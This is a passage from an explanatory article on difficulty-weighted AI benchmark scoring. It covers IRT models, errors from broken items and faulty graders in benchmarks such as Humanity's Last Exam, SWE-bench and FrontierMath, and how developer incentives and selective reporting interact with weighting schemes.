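The simplest remedy is a separate scale for each domain, as in Epoch's software and mathematics versions. Readers can understand these without learning new statistics, and a company that wants a coding model can ignore the mathematics score. However, domain scores are less precise. Epoch requires four benchmarks for a general score but only two for a domain score, and an estimate from two equally noisy benchmarks has about 1.4 times the standard error of an estimate from four. Domain scales also can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch's method makes all the scales rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

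Multidimensional IRT estimates several abilities at once. With two, the chance of success is

$$P_{mj} = \sigma\big(k_{j1}\,\theta_{m1} + k_{j2}\,\theta_{m2} - d_j\big).$$

The loadings $k_{j1}$ and $k_{j2}$ set how much item $j$ depends on each ability, and $d_j$ sets how hard it is overall. A correct answer counts towards each ability in proportion to its loading. Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, warns that forcing several abilities onto one scale can distort item parameters, scores and especially conclusions about growth. The usual multidimensional formula adds the abilities together, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in the other, which is wrong for an item that requires both chemistry and programming.

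Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that the extra abilities are useful in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected 65 models' results on 109,564 items and fitted one general ability plus several others. Their method used a new model's answers to just 16 items to predict its scores on 112 other tasks. The average error was less than 7 percentage points, and the method did better than IRT with a single ability. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which now include most of the strongest ones.

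Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) is less convincing on this point. It fitted two abilities to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions and correctly predicted 79% of unseen results. The baseline reached 70%, but it ignored difficulty by assuming that a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. The improvement may therefore come more from estimating difficulty than from adding a second ability. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on unseen questions.

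Estimating several abilities also requires much more data. If 30 models attempt 500 items, 1PL estimates 530 numbers from 15,000 results, or about 28 results per number. With three abilities per model, and three loadings and a difficulty per item, there are 2,090 numbers and only about seven results for each. The four-ability refit of the ECI had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated fits produced different sets of four abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten fits placed the human groups differently.

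The results can be hard to interpret too. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension was too few for a safety benchmark but couldn't identify what the other dimensions measured. Anyone who wants a single ranking must still choose how much weight to give each ability. For most public leaderboards, a few domain scores are probably the better compromise.

The cheapest option is to keep a single scale and report which models it fits badly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use person-fit statistics for this, which measure how surprising a model's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. A common version compares the log-likelihood of the model's answers with the value expected at that ability:

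$$Z = \frac{\ell - \mathrm{E}[\ell]}{\mathrm{SD}[\ell]}.$$

In the ten-item example, Model A's $Z$ is 1.0 under 1PL, so its answers fit the formula a little better than average. Model B's is −2.7, because it failed an easy item and solved two hard ones. With only ten items, $Z$ is a rough guide, but a leaderboard could easily include it next to each score. It can't explain B's unusual pattern, but it gives the evaluator a reason to read B's answers to items 6, 9 and 10 before anyone relies on its score.

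## How errors in difficulty change rankings

An error in an item's weight can change a ranking only if it changes the gap between two models. Suppose that item $j$ should weigh $w_j$ but gets $w_j + e_j$. The gap between models A and B then changes by

$$\sum_j e_j\,(y_{Aj} - y_{Bj}).$$

Errors on items that both models solve or both fail cancel, just as the weights themselves do. (If the weights must add up to 1, such errors stretch or shrink the gap slightly, but they can't change who leads.)

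Errors in difficulty are most likely to reverse the ranking of two models that have close scores but solve different items. Suppose one model solves five more items than another, and the weights average 1 but are each typically off by 30%. If the two models differ on 25 items, the errors typically change the gap by 1.5 items and are very unlikely to reverse the ranking. If they differ on 205 items, the errors typically change the gap by 4.3, and the wrong model ranks higher about one time in eight.

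Raw accuracy avoids this problem because nobody estimates its weights. 1PL mostly avoids it too. When every model attempts every item, 1PL ranks them by their number of correct answers, however wrong the estimated difficulties are. When models attempt different items, a model's estimated ability shifts by roughly the average error in the difficulties of the items it took. Independent errors of 0.5 on each of 100 items would shift it by only about 0.05. But if a developer places a whole test 0.5 too high on the scale, a model that took only that test gains 0.5, which multiplies its apparent odds of success by 1.6.

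When the target mix is chosen in advance, an error in difficulty matters if it puts an item in the wrong level. In the ten-item example, with a target of one third for each level, model A leads 67% to 61%. If the tester labels item 6 medium instead of easy, the two models tie at 67%.

### The heaviest weights are the least certain

Inverse solve-rate weighting is much more exposed. If the $n$ models in the calibration pool succeed independently, the relative error of a measured solve rate is

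$$\frac{\text{SE}(\hat p)}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

The weight $1/p$ has roughly the same relative error. With 20 models, the figures are as follows.

| True solve rate | Correct weight | Relative error | Typical error in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 67% | 6.7 |

The hard item weighs nine times as much as the easy one, and the error in its weight is 81 times as large. If two of 20 models solve an item instead of one, its weight halves from 20 to 10, whereas going from 18 models to 19 lowers it only from 1.11 to 1.05.

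In a pool of 20 models, an item with a true solve rate of 0.1 has the expected two solvers only 29% of the time. It has one solver 27% of the time and none 12% of the time, in which case its weight is whatever cap the developer chose. These errors can change rankings when two models differ on only two items. If one model solves an item with a true solve rate of 0.1 and the other solves one with a rate of 0.2, inverse weighting should rank the first model higher. With 20 models in the pool, it ranks the second higher 13% of the time and gives them equal scores another 12% of the time.

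InfraBench's rule, which adds 0.1 to the failure rate, handles this better. The typical error in its weights is 0.07 for both the easy item and the hard one, which is a third of the easy item's weight but only 7% of the hard item's.

### Why broken items look hard

A larger pool reduces random error, but it doesn't help with broken items, whose answer key, wording or grader is wrong. Suppose nine in ten models know the answer to a multiple-choice question, but the key names an option that only one in 20 chooses. The measured solve rate is then 0.05 instead of 0.9, which raises the inverse weight from 1.1 to 20 and makes one of the lightest questions on the test one of the heaviest.

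This happened on a large scale in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the questions with help from AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. On text-only questions where they changed the problem or the answer, seven models' average score rose from 14% to 48%.

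Judging by the published scores, those questions made up about a quarter of the text-only set. The same models averaged about 37% on the rest, so the questions that had looked hardest were easier than the others once corrected. The 48% may be somewhat too high, since the checkers consulted models' answers and may have found it easier to repair a question when the models agreed.

The way HLE's organisers collected questions made such mistakes more likely. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that they screened out questions that leading models could already answer. A question with a wrong key passes that screen easily. Reviewers also did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, and solutions to very hard questions usually take longer to verify.

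Broken items also make up a growing share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items are broken and no model can pass them. Broken items then account for about 10% of the failures of a model that solves half of the sound items, and 84% of the failures of a model that solves 99% of them.

OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the task did not specify. For one of these tasks, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses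 any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had left out. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, so its figures don't show how much more common flaws are among hard tasks than among easy ones.

Some broken items look too easy instead. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 200 tasks, and human reviewers flagged 249. The human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

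The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. An advantage of difficulty weights is that they would give little credit for tasks that accept incomplete work.

### What each rule does with a broken item

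Suppose a 100-item test has the same proportions of easy, medium and hard items as the ten-item example, but five of the easy items have wrong answer keys, which lower their solve rates to 0.05. Those five items carry 5% of the total weight under equal weighting, 11% under InfraBench's rule and 25% under inverse solve-rate weighting.

The next table shows the scores models A and B would get after various mistakes were corrected, assuming that A had the right answer wherever the key was wrong, as did nine in ten models.

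| Mistake, now corrected | Equal weights: A, B | Inverse solve rate: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 70% | 35%, 83% |
| Grader wrongly failed B on item 6 | 80%, 80% | 35%, 87% |
| Wrong key for item 9 | 90%, 60% | 54%, 71% |
| Wrong keys for items 9 and 10 | 100%, 50% | 100%, 43% |

The mistake on the easy item erases A's lead under equal weights but barely changes the scores under inverse weighting. But with inverse weights, correcting two wrong answer keys on items that looked hard turns a 48-point lead for B into a 57-point lead for A. B had been ahead because it gave the same two wrong answers as the key.

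A model can match a faulty answer key by chance or because it has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the real software had added this parameter in a later version. With equal weights, the 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. Extra credit for rarely solved tasks would make them worth more, and so reward a model mainly for having seen the project's later history.

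1PL can't distinguish a broken item from a hard one, because with complete data its difficulty estimate depends only on how many models solved the item, not on which ones. A broken item then affects the ranking exactly as much as it does under raw accuracy.

2PL can do better because it also estimates discrimination. Stronger models normally succeed more often on an item, but if the answer key is wrong, they tend to avoid the keyed answer while weaker models sometimes pick it by chance, which makes the estimated discrimination low or negative. For example, one prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety test, asked for a demeaning story about a "bird", meaning a woman. Truong and colleagues found that models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher than models that understood the request.

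2PL weights a correct answer by the item's discrimination, so a model loses credit for matching the key when the discrimination is negative. Some fits don't allow negative values, including those with the log-normal prior that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used. In these fits, the discrimination of an item that would otherwise have a negative value moves towards zero. Either way, models no longer gain credit by matching an incorrect key, although the item still provides less information than a corrected one would.

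This protection fails if the strongest models are the ones that have memorised the answers. Newer models are usually stronger, and their training data covers more recent text, so a task that can be passed only from memory could appear to discriminate very well. 2PL would then give it extra weight.

### Using the response matrix to find broken items

Reviewers can also use these patterns to find flawed items. Truong and colleagues prove that if 1PL holds, success on one item cannot correlate negatively with success on any other. For nine benchmarks, they calculated each item's average correlation with the other items and gave experts the 50 most suspicious items from each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged items had real flaws.

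In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, many of the flaws were in the grading. For a question about what Peter paid for popsicles and ice cream, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The method worked better with more models and with models from more developers. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is more than many benchmark developers have.

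*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compared many such signals by how often each ranked a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A signal no better than chance would score 0.5.

| Signal | High school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL difficulty | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
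| 2PL discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |
| Signed isotonic $R^2$ | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |

The last signal, which the researchers devised themselves, compares items in pairs. For each pair, it measures the share of the variation in one item's results that an increasing function of the other's results can explain. The value is negative if the two tend to move in opposite directions. An item's score is the average over all pairs that include it.

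Difficulty identifies broken items better than chance on all three benchmarks, as one would expect if broken items tend to look hard, but discrimination is a better signal. However, the comparison probably overstates how well discrimination and the new measure perform. Some of the labels for bad items came from Truong and colleagues, who used correlations between items to choose which ones to review. They were therefore less likely to review and label a broken item that correlated normally with the others.

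A person still needs to read each suspicious item, because deleting them all automatically would also remove sound items that test a neglected skill.

### When a ranking survives the corrections

Whether broken items change a ranking depends on how unevenly they hurt the models. Let $\beta$ be the share of the total weight on broken items, and let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the shares of that weight that each model wrongly lost. If the weights stay fixed, then

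$$\text{correct gap} = \text{measured gap} + \beta\,(\ell_A - \ell_B).$$

If both models lost the same share, their scores rise together after the correction and the gap stays the same, however large $\beta$ is.

FrontierMath seems to be such a case. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the numbers by tier.

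| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| **Share corrected or removed** | **43%** | **38%** |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

Digital Applied (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that all scores rose while the rankings stayed similar. This suggests that even many errors can leave an equally weighted ranking mostly unchanged.

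Errors were no more common in Tier 4 than in the easier tiers. This is consistent with the finding that broken items look hard, because experts assign the tiers and a wrong answer key doesn't move a problem into a higher one. Weighting by expert tier would not have shifted weight towards the broken problems, unlike weighting by solve rate. But Tier 4's errors were harder to repair. Epoch AI removed seven of the 19 affected problems there, compared with five of 128 in the other tiers.

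An earlier correction shows that a few errors can affect models unevenly. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem and a faulty statement for another. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five models or settings that solved the first problem, all from OpenAI. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected version of the second. Each of the 48 private problems was worth 2.1 points, so the two problems together give GPT-5.2 Pro 4.2 points and give other developers' models none.

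Humanity's Last Exam gives a similar result overall. Correcting the questions raised the seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points and left their order the same, apart from separating two models that had tied. On the corrected questions alone, however, the order at the top changed.

| | All text-only questions, before and after | Corrected questions only, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4%, 48.2% | 19.0%, 48.9% |
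| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0%, 46.8% | 20.0%, 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4%, 43.3% | 14.4%, 52.5% |

GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first on those questions. They make up about 26% of the total with equal weights, so the correction reduced GPT-5.2's overall deficit to Gemini 3 Pro by 2.2 points. Inverse weights would have given them roughly 48% of the total and reduced the deficit by about 3.9 points, assuming every question within each group had the group's average solve rate. Gemini 3 Pro would still have led, but the larger reduction is evidence that giving hard questions more weight magnifies the effect of errors.

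The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. At least 1,500 of the original questions now have no weight, a larger change than most reweighting schemes would make.

Rankings can also be wrong when all questions have equal weight. According to Truong and colleagues, about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, and correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest. The best models solve nearly every valid question on GSM8K, so their scores are close together. A model that loses two or three more points than its rivals to invalid questions can fall from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

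### Errors that grow with difficulty

FrontierMath's ranking was stable, but it might have changed if hard items had carried extra weight. Such weights can raise $\beta$, and the errors may also affect models more unevenly on hard items than on easy ones. The best evidence for this unevenness comes from Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems.

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had a mathematician go through every problem twice. They edited 14.6% of the problems and tagged 5.6% as unsuitable for automatic grading. Some of the tagged problems relied on a missing figure, and others required a proof or an estimate. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's answer was worth 18.44 out of 20 points under the competition's rules, but the automatic judge marked it wrong.

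They then had two language models grade five models' answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. One grader was Omni-Judge, which came with the benchmark, and the other was GPT-5 mini. The table shows how many points higher or lower each model scored with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini.

| | Tier 1 (easiest) | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | −3.9 | −5.7 | −6.7 |
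| DeepSeek v3.2 | −3.1 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −3.3 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −12.0 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −1.5 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 |

Switching the judge changes the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking by 1.8 points on the easiest problems and by 15.9 points on the hardest (Tier 4). Even when all problems count equally, Gemini 3 Pro ranks first with GPT-5 mini as the judge but not with Omni-Judge. The ranking depends more on the choice of judge as a developer shifts more weight to Tier 4.

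Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases where the problem and reference answer were both correct. It often treated equal expressions as different, in one case because a fraction was written in a different form.

The mathematicians also found errors in the problem or reference answer in 14 of the 100 cases, even though the researchers had already cleaned the dataset. In one case, the reference listed four pairs of numbers as the complete solution. GPT-5 correctly gave a more general answer, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been instructed to trust the reference. The sample includes only cases where the two judges disagreed, so it would miss any wrong reference answer that misled both.

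### Ranking rules under random noise

Hariri and colleagues directly compared how luck affects different ranking rules. When they kept only one of the 80 attempts at each question, they compared each rule's ranking with both the full accuracy ranking and the rule's own ranking from all 80 attempts.

On HMMT'25, plain accuracy tied with 20 other rules for the best agreement with the full accuracy ranking. That reference favours accuracy, so comparing each rule's single-attempt rankings with its own full ranking is a fairer test of how little luck affects the rule. By that measure, the best rule on three of the four competitions was a version of 1PL that ranks models by the lower end of the uncertainty range around their ability. Its Kendall's tau averaged between 0.80 and 0.83.

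A scoring rule can produce consistent rankings that still differ from the accuracy ranking. With all 120 questions pooled, the most consistent rule was Nanson's, a voting method that repeatedly eliminates the candidates with below-average scores. Its single-attempt rankings had a tau of 0.89 with its own full ranking but only 0.81 with the full accuracy ranking. Single-attempt accuracy rankings had a tau of 0.87 with the full accuracy ranking.

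The experiment varied only luck and left any mistakes in the questions or answer keys in place. More attempts reduce the effect of luck, but 80 attempts at a question with a wrong key only give a precise estimate of the wrong solve rate. A developer who wants to give hard items more weight therefore has to check them, starting with the heaviest. In the 100-item example, the 25 items that look hardest carry 75% of the inverse weight and include all five broken ones, so a reviewer could find every broken item by reading a quarter of the test.

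## What developers do when hard items are worth more

An item's weight also determines how much a developer gains by getting its model to pass that item. These are the percentage points each item is worth in the ten-item example with Models A and B.

| | Equal weights | InfraBench's rule | Inverse solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One easy item | 10 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| One medium item | 10 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
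| One hard item | 10 | 22.7 | 32.6 |
| Everything A still fails (items 9 and 10) | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Everything B still fails (items 6, 7 and 8) | 30 | 32 | 17 |

A developer with a limited budget will work on the items that earn the most points per dollar. Suppose it costs $10,000 to get a model to solve an easy item. A hard item is then a better investment only if it costs less than $10,000 under equal weights, or less than $90,000 under inverse weights.

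The effect depends on which items the model still fails. Model A fails only hard items, so its developer can only work on those under any of these rules. Model B already solves both hard items, and inverse weighting nearly halves the reward for fixing its three failures on more routine items, which may be the ones its customers complain about.

A developer can try to gain the extra points for hard items by improving the skill the items test, by training narrowly on the items themselves, or by choosing which results to publish.

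### The best weights when a developer responds

Economists use principal-agent models for situations in which one party sets a reward and another decides how hard to work for it. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply one to benchmarks. A designer publishes a weight for each item. A lab then decides how much to spend on activities such as pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning. The designer wants the weights that do the most good once the lab has responded, after subtracting the lab's costs and the burden of the risk it takes. The solution is

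$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M w.$$

Here $v^*$ is the list of best weights. $w$, which stood for weights in earlier formulas, now stands for the value to society of better performance on each item. $M$ is a table of improvability. Its entry for a single item is large if the lab can easily improve its performance on that item, and its entry for a pair is large if the same training improves performance on both. $\Sigma$ is a similar table for the noise in the results, including luck in training runs, and $r$ measures how much the lab dislikes risk.

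With only one item, the improvability $x$ and the noise variance $s$ are ordinary numbers. Given a weight $v$, the lab spends until further improvement would cost more than it earns. This produces an improvement of $xv$ at a cost of $\tfrac12 xv^2$. Society gains $wxv$, and the lab's dislike of risk costs $\tfrac12 rsv^2$, so the net benefit is

$$wxv - \tfrac12 xv^2 - \tfrac12 rsv^2.$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

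$$v^* = \frac{xw}{x + rs}.$$

If the results have no noise, or the lab doesn't mind risk, the best weight is the item's value. Otherwise the weight should be lower, and the reduction is largest for items that take the most resources to improve.

Difficulty does not appear in the formula. Suppose $rs = 1$, an easy item has an improvability of 4, and a hard item has an improvability of 0.25. The best weights are then 0.8 times the easy item's value and 0.2 times the hard item's value. Inverse solve-rate weighting would make the hard item count nine times as much as the easy one, which would be right only if improving the hard item were worth 36 times as much as improving the easy one. But some hard items take little effort to improve. In InfraBench's server task, almost every agent failed to remove a marker, and a little training might well fix that. If so, the formula would leave the item's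 weight close to its value.

The formula also partly supports the case for giving easy items less weight. If every model already passes an item, nobody can improve on it, so $x$ is zero and so is the best weight. The same is true of an item so hard that no affordable training would help.

An item's best weight also depends on which other items the same training improves. Suppose the same training improves two equally valuable items by the same amount, but one has nine times the noise variance of the other. If every entry in $M$ is 1, $r$ is 1 and the variances are 1 and 9, the best weights are 0.95 and 0.11. If the items needed separate training, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.1. The more precise item gets extra weight because rewarding it also improves the noisy one. A designer who cares about a hard skill that is difficult to measure may therefore do better by putting weight on easier items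 that the same training improves.

The basic model has only one lab, but Haupt and colleagues show that adding a competitor changes $r$ without changing the form of the rule. A bigger limitation is that a gain on an item has the same value in the model however the lab achieved it, so a memorised answer counts as progress unless the designer lowers the item's value to allow for memorisation.

### An audit of a standard set of items

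Haupt and colleagues estimated value, improvability and noise for the items in OLMES, a standard collection that includes MMLU and several other multiple-choice tests. They based value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers how much they wanted AI to automate their tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model matched each item to the work activities it draws on most. To estimate improvability, they measured how more training of each kind changed the results of models with 4 billion parameters, and converted the training into its cost in dollars. To estimate noise, they compared eight training runs of a smaller model that differed only in their random starting points.

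Few items matched what workers wanted. Only 6% of the links between items and activities, weighted by strength, led to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. Between 27% and 29% led to activities where they wanted little or no AI involvement. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items ranked below at least one general-knowledge item by the workers' standards.

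Fine-tuning on examples was the cheapest way to improve 50% of the items, reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35%, and pretraining for 14%. The items that depended on pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those that responded best to fine-tuning, so a lab would tend to neglect them if all items had equal weight. HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, had about three times as much noise as MMLU even after adjusting for difficulty, so noise is a separate reason to change an item's weight.

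Mathematics has a low value because the researchers asked only workers. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out consumers, companies, students, scientists and safety, and a research institute would surely rank mathematics higher. The models were also far smaller than today's best. Most importantly for difficulty weights, the audit excluded items that its models almost always passed or almost always failed, so it gives little information about the hardest ones. Haupt and colleagues do not calculate final weights, which would require choosing a value for $r$ and a single measure of value.

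### Whether developers work on what rankings reward

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) analyze a model in which developers divide their investment among several capabilities to win as many comparisons with rivals as possible. The reward for a small improvement is the capability's weight multiplied by how much the improvement raises the chance of winning. If that chance follows a logistic curve, it rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit of improvement when two models are level, but only 0.105 when they are two units apart. Doubling a capability's weight may therefore fail to attract investment from a developer that is far ahead or far behind.

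The researchers also examined data from LM Arena, a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. Developers improved more in categories where they trailed their competitors, but kept their distinct strengths. This is consistent with developers working on their weak points. It could also happen because copying a rival is easier than leading, or because a category score that was low by chance tends to recover. The pattern doesn't show how much effort developers would shift if hard items became worth more.

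### Training on the test

When items are public, a developer can train on them directly. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to put its model first. It covers each of 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and each of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard's 24 tasks. It assumes that training on a subject or task gives the model a perfect score on it and leaves the model's other scores unchanged.

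They compared four ways of combining the task scores: the mean, the median, pairwise majority, and mean win rate. Under pairwise majority, the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. The table gives the number of tasks that the median model would need.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
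|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean is easy to manipulate because a large gain on one task can offset low scores on others. Suppose one model scores 80% on each of ten tasks, another scores 60% on each, and eight more score in between on every task. If the weakest model's developer trains it to score 100% on five tasks, its mean rises to 80% and it ties for first place. Under mean win rate, it would need to score 100% on nine tasks to tie, because beating the leader by 20 points on a task counts no more than beating it by one.

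These assumptions are generous to a cheating developer, since leaked data may raise scores only partly and may harm performance elsewhere. The developer of the median model is also unlikely to cheat. The rules differ less in absolute terms in the share of models that could reach the top of BIG-Bench Hard by training on five tasks or fewer. That share is about 1.0% under the mean, 0.5% under mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority.

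The study did not test difficulty weights, but the 100-item version of the example suggests that they make manipulation easier. Under equal weights, a model that solves only the 60 easy items would have to memorise 21 more answers to overtake A, which also solves the 20 medium items. Under inverse weights, memorising the answers to five hard items would be enough.

Mean win rate isn't a simple remedy, because its effect on a pass-or-fail item with solve rate $p$ depends on how it counts ties. If a tie counts as a win, as in this study, solving the item raises a model's win rate on it by about $p$, so easy items are worth the most. If a tie counts as half a win, all items are worth the same. If a tie counts for nothing, the gain is $1-p$, nearly the same as InfraBench's rule. Mean win rate also depends on which models are compared. Gordienko and colleagues note that this was one reason HELM,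 a widely used suite of language-model tests, used mean scores for its 2025 edition.

### Choosing which results to publish

Leaving a benchmark out of an announcement gives it a weight of zero. That is partly why V4 Pro looked two months behind on DeepSeek's own benchmarks and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI highlights three tests missing from DeepSeek's report: the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, PortBench and the cybersecurity challenges. V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on each. On CAISI's other six benchmarks, V4 Pro led by an average of 0.7 points.

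This doesn't prove that DeepSeek hid bad results, since PortBench is not public and DeepSeek presumably had no result to report. It also doesn't prove that DeepSeek had trained on public tests. The model scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and only 44% on PortBench, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a similar gap, scoring 73% and 41%. PortBench may separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply than SWE-bench Verified does.

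CAISI found a similar disagreement in July. The Chinese developer Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 42% on PortBench, compared with 87% and 61% for Opus 4.8. Z.ai published no results for cybersecurity, resistance to hijacking, or safeguards against misuse.

A developer can also pick a different version of its model for each test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" in this way. In the ten-item example, a developer that owned both models could report A's results on items 1 to 8 and B's on items 9 and 10. The combined score would be 100% under any weights, even though neither model solves more than eight items.

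Outsiders can rarely check such claims. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. For 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 17% of them on average.

Some evidence suggests that selective reporting and training for tests have had only a small effect overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models' estimated capabilities on nine recent benchmarks that major labs had reported and ten that none of them had. The estimates were only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two to three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large. But the comparison averages over all developers, so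 a few could gain much more. It also counts a benchmark as reported if any of eight labs had published a score on it, so it doesn't separate the benchmarks a lab chose to report from those that only other labs reported.

A developer who wants a higher average has the most reason to leave out hard tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a chapter of the same textbook as *Data*, compares this to hospitals starting to avoid severely ill patients after New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart surgery. If its developer could leave out items 9 and 10, A would score 100% under any weights. A designer can prevent this by fixing the list of tests in advance and counting missing results as failures.

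### Influence on the calibration pool

If weights come from solve rates, a developer might try to change them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* presents a model in which companies spend money to shift a benchmark's weights towards items that favour them. In the model, companies spend more when scores affect regulation or sales, and when outsiders can influence the design more easily. The model is theoretical, and the following example is hypothetical.

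With the original pool of 20 models, inverse weights put B ahead of A by 83% to 35%. Suppose six near-copies of B join the pool, each solving exactly the items that B solves. More models now solve items 9 and 10, so their weight drops from 10 to 3.25 each, while items 6, 7 and 8 gain weight. A now leads by 65.0% to 64.2%. If B's developer had released the model for anyone to modify, A's developer could make the copies and enter them.

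The same thing could happen without bad intent, because enthusiasts often publish modified versions of popular models. The 4,507 models in the BIG-Bench Hard data came from only 718 accounts, and many were closely related. Limiting each account or model family to one model in the pool would reduce the problem.

### Safeguards

The strongest reason to give hard items more weight is that developers may otherwise keep improving what their models already do well. Agents on InfraBench usually completed the repair but neglected the cleanup, and extra credit for cleanup gives developers a reason to fix that. The argument depends on whether teaching a model the skill is the cheapest way to pass the item. If that costs a developer 50 times as much as having the model memorise the answer, tripling the item's weight triples the reward for both but doesn't change their relative cost. Safeguards therefore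 have to make memorising more expensive relative to teaching the skill.

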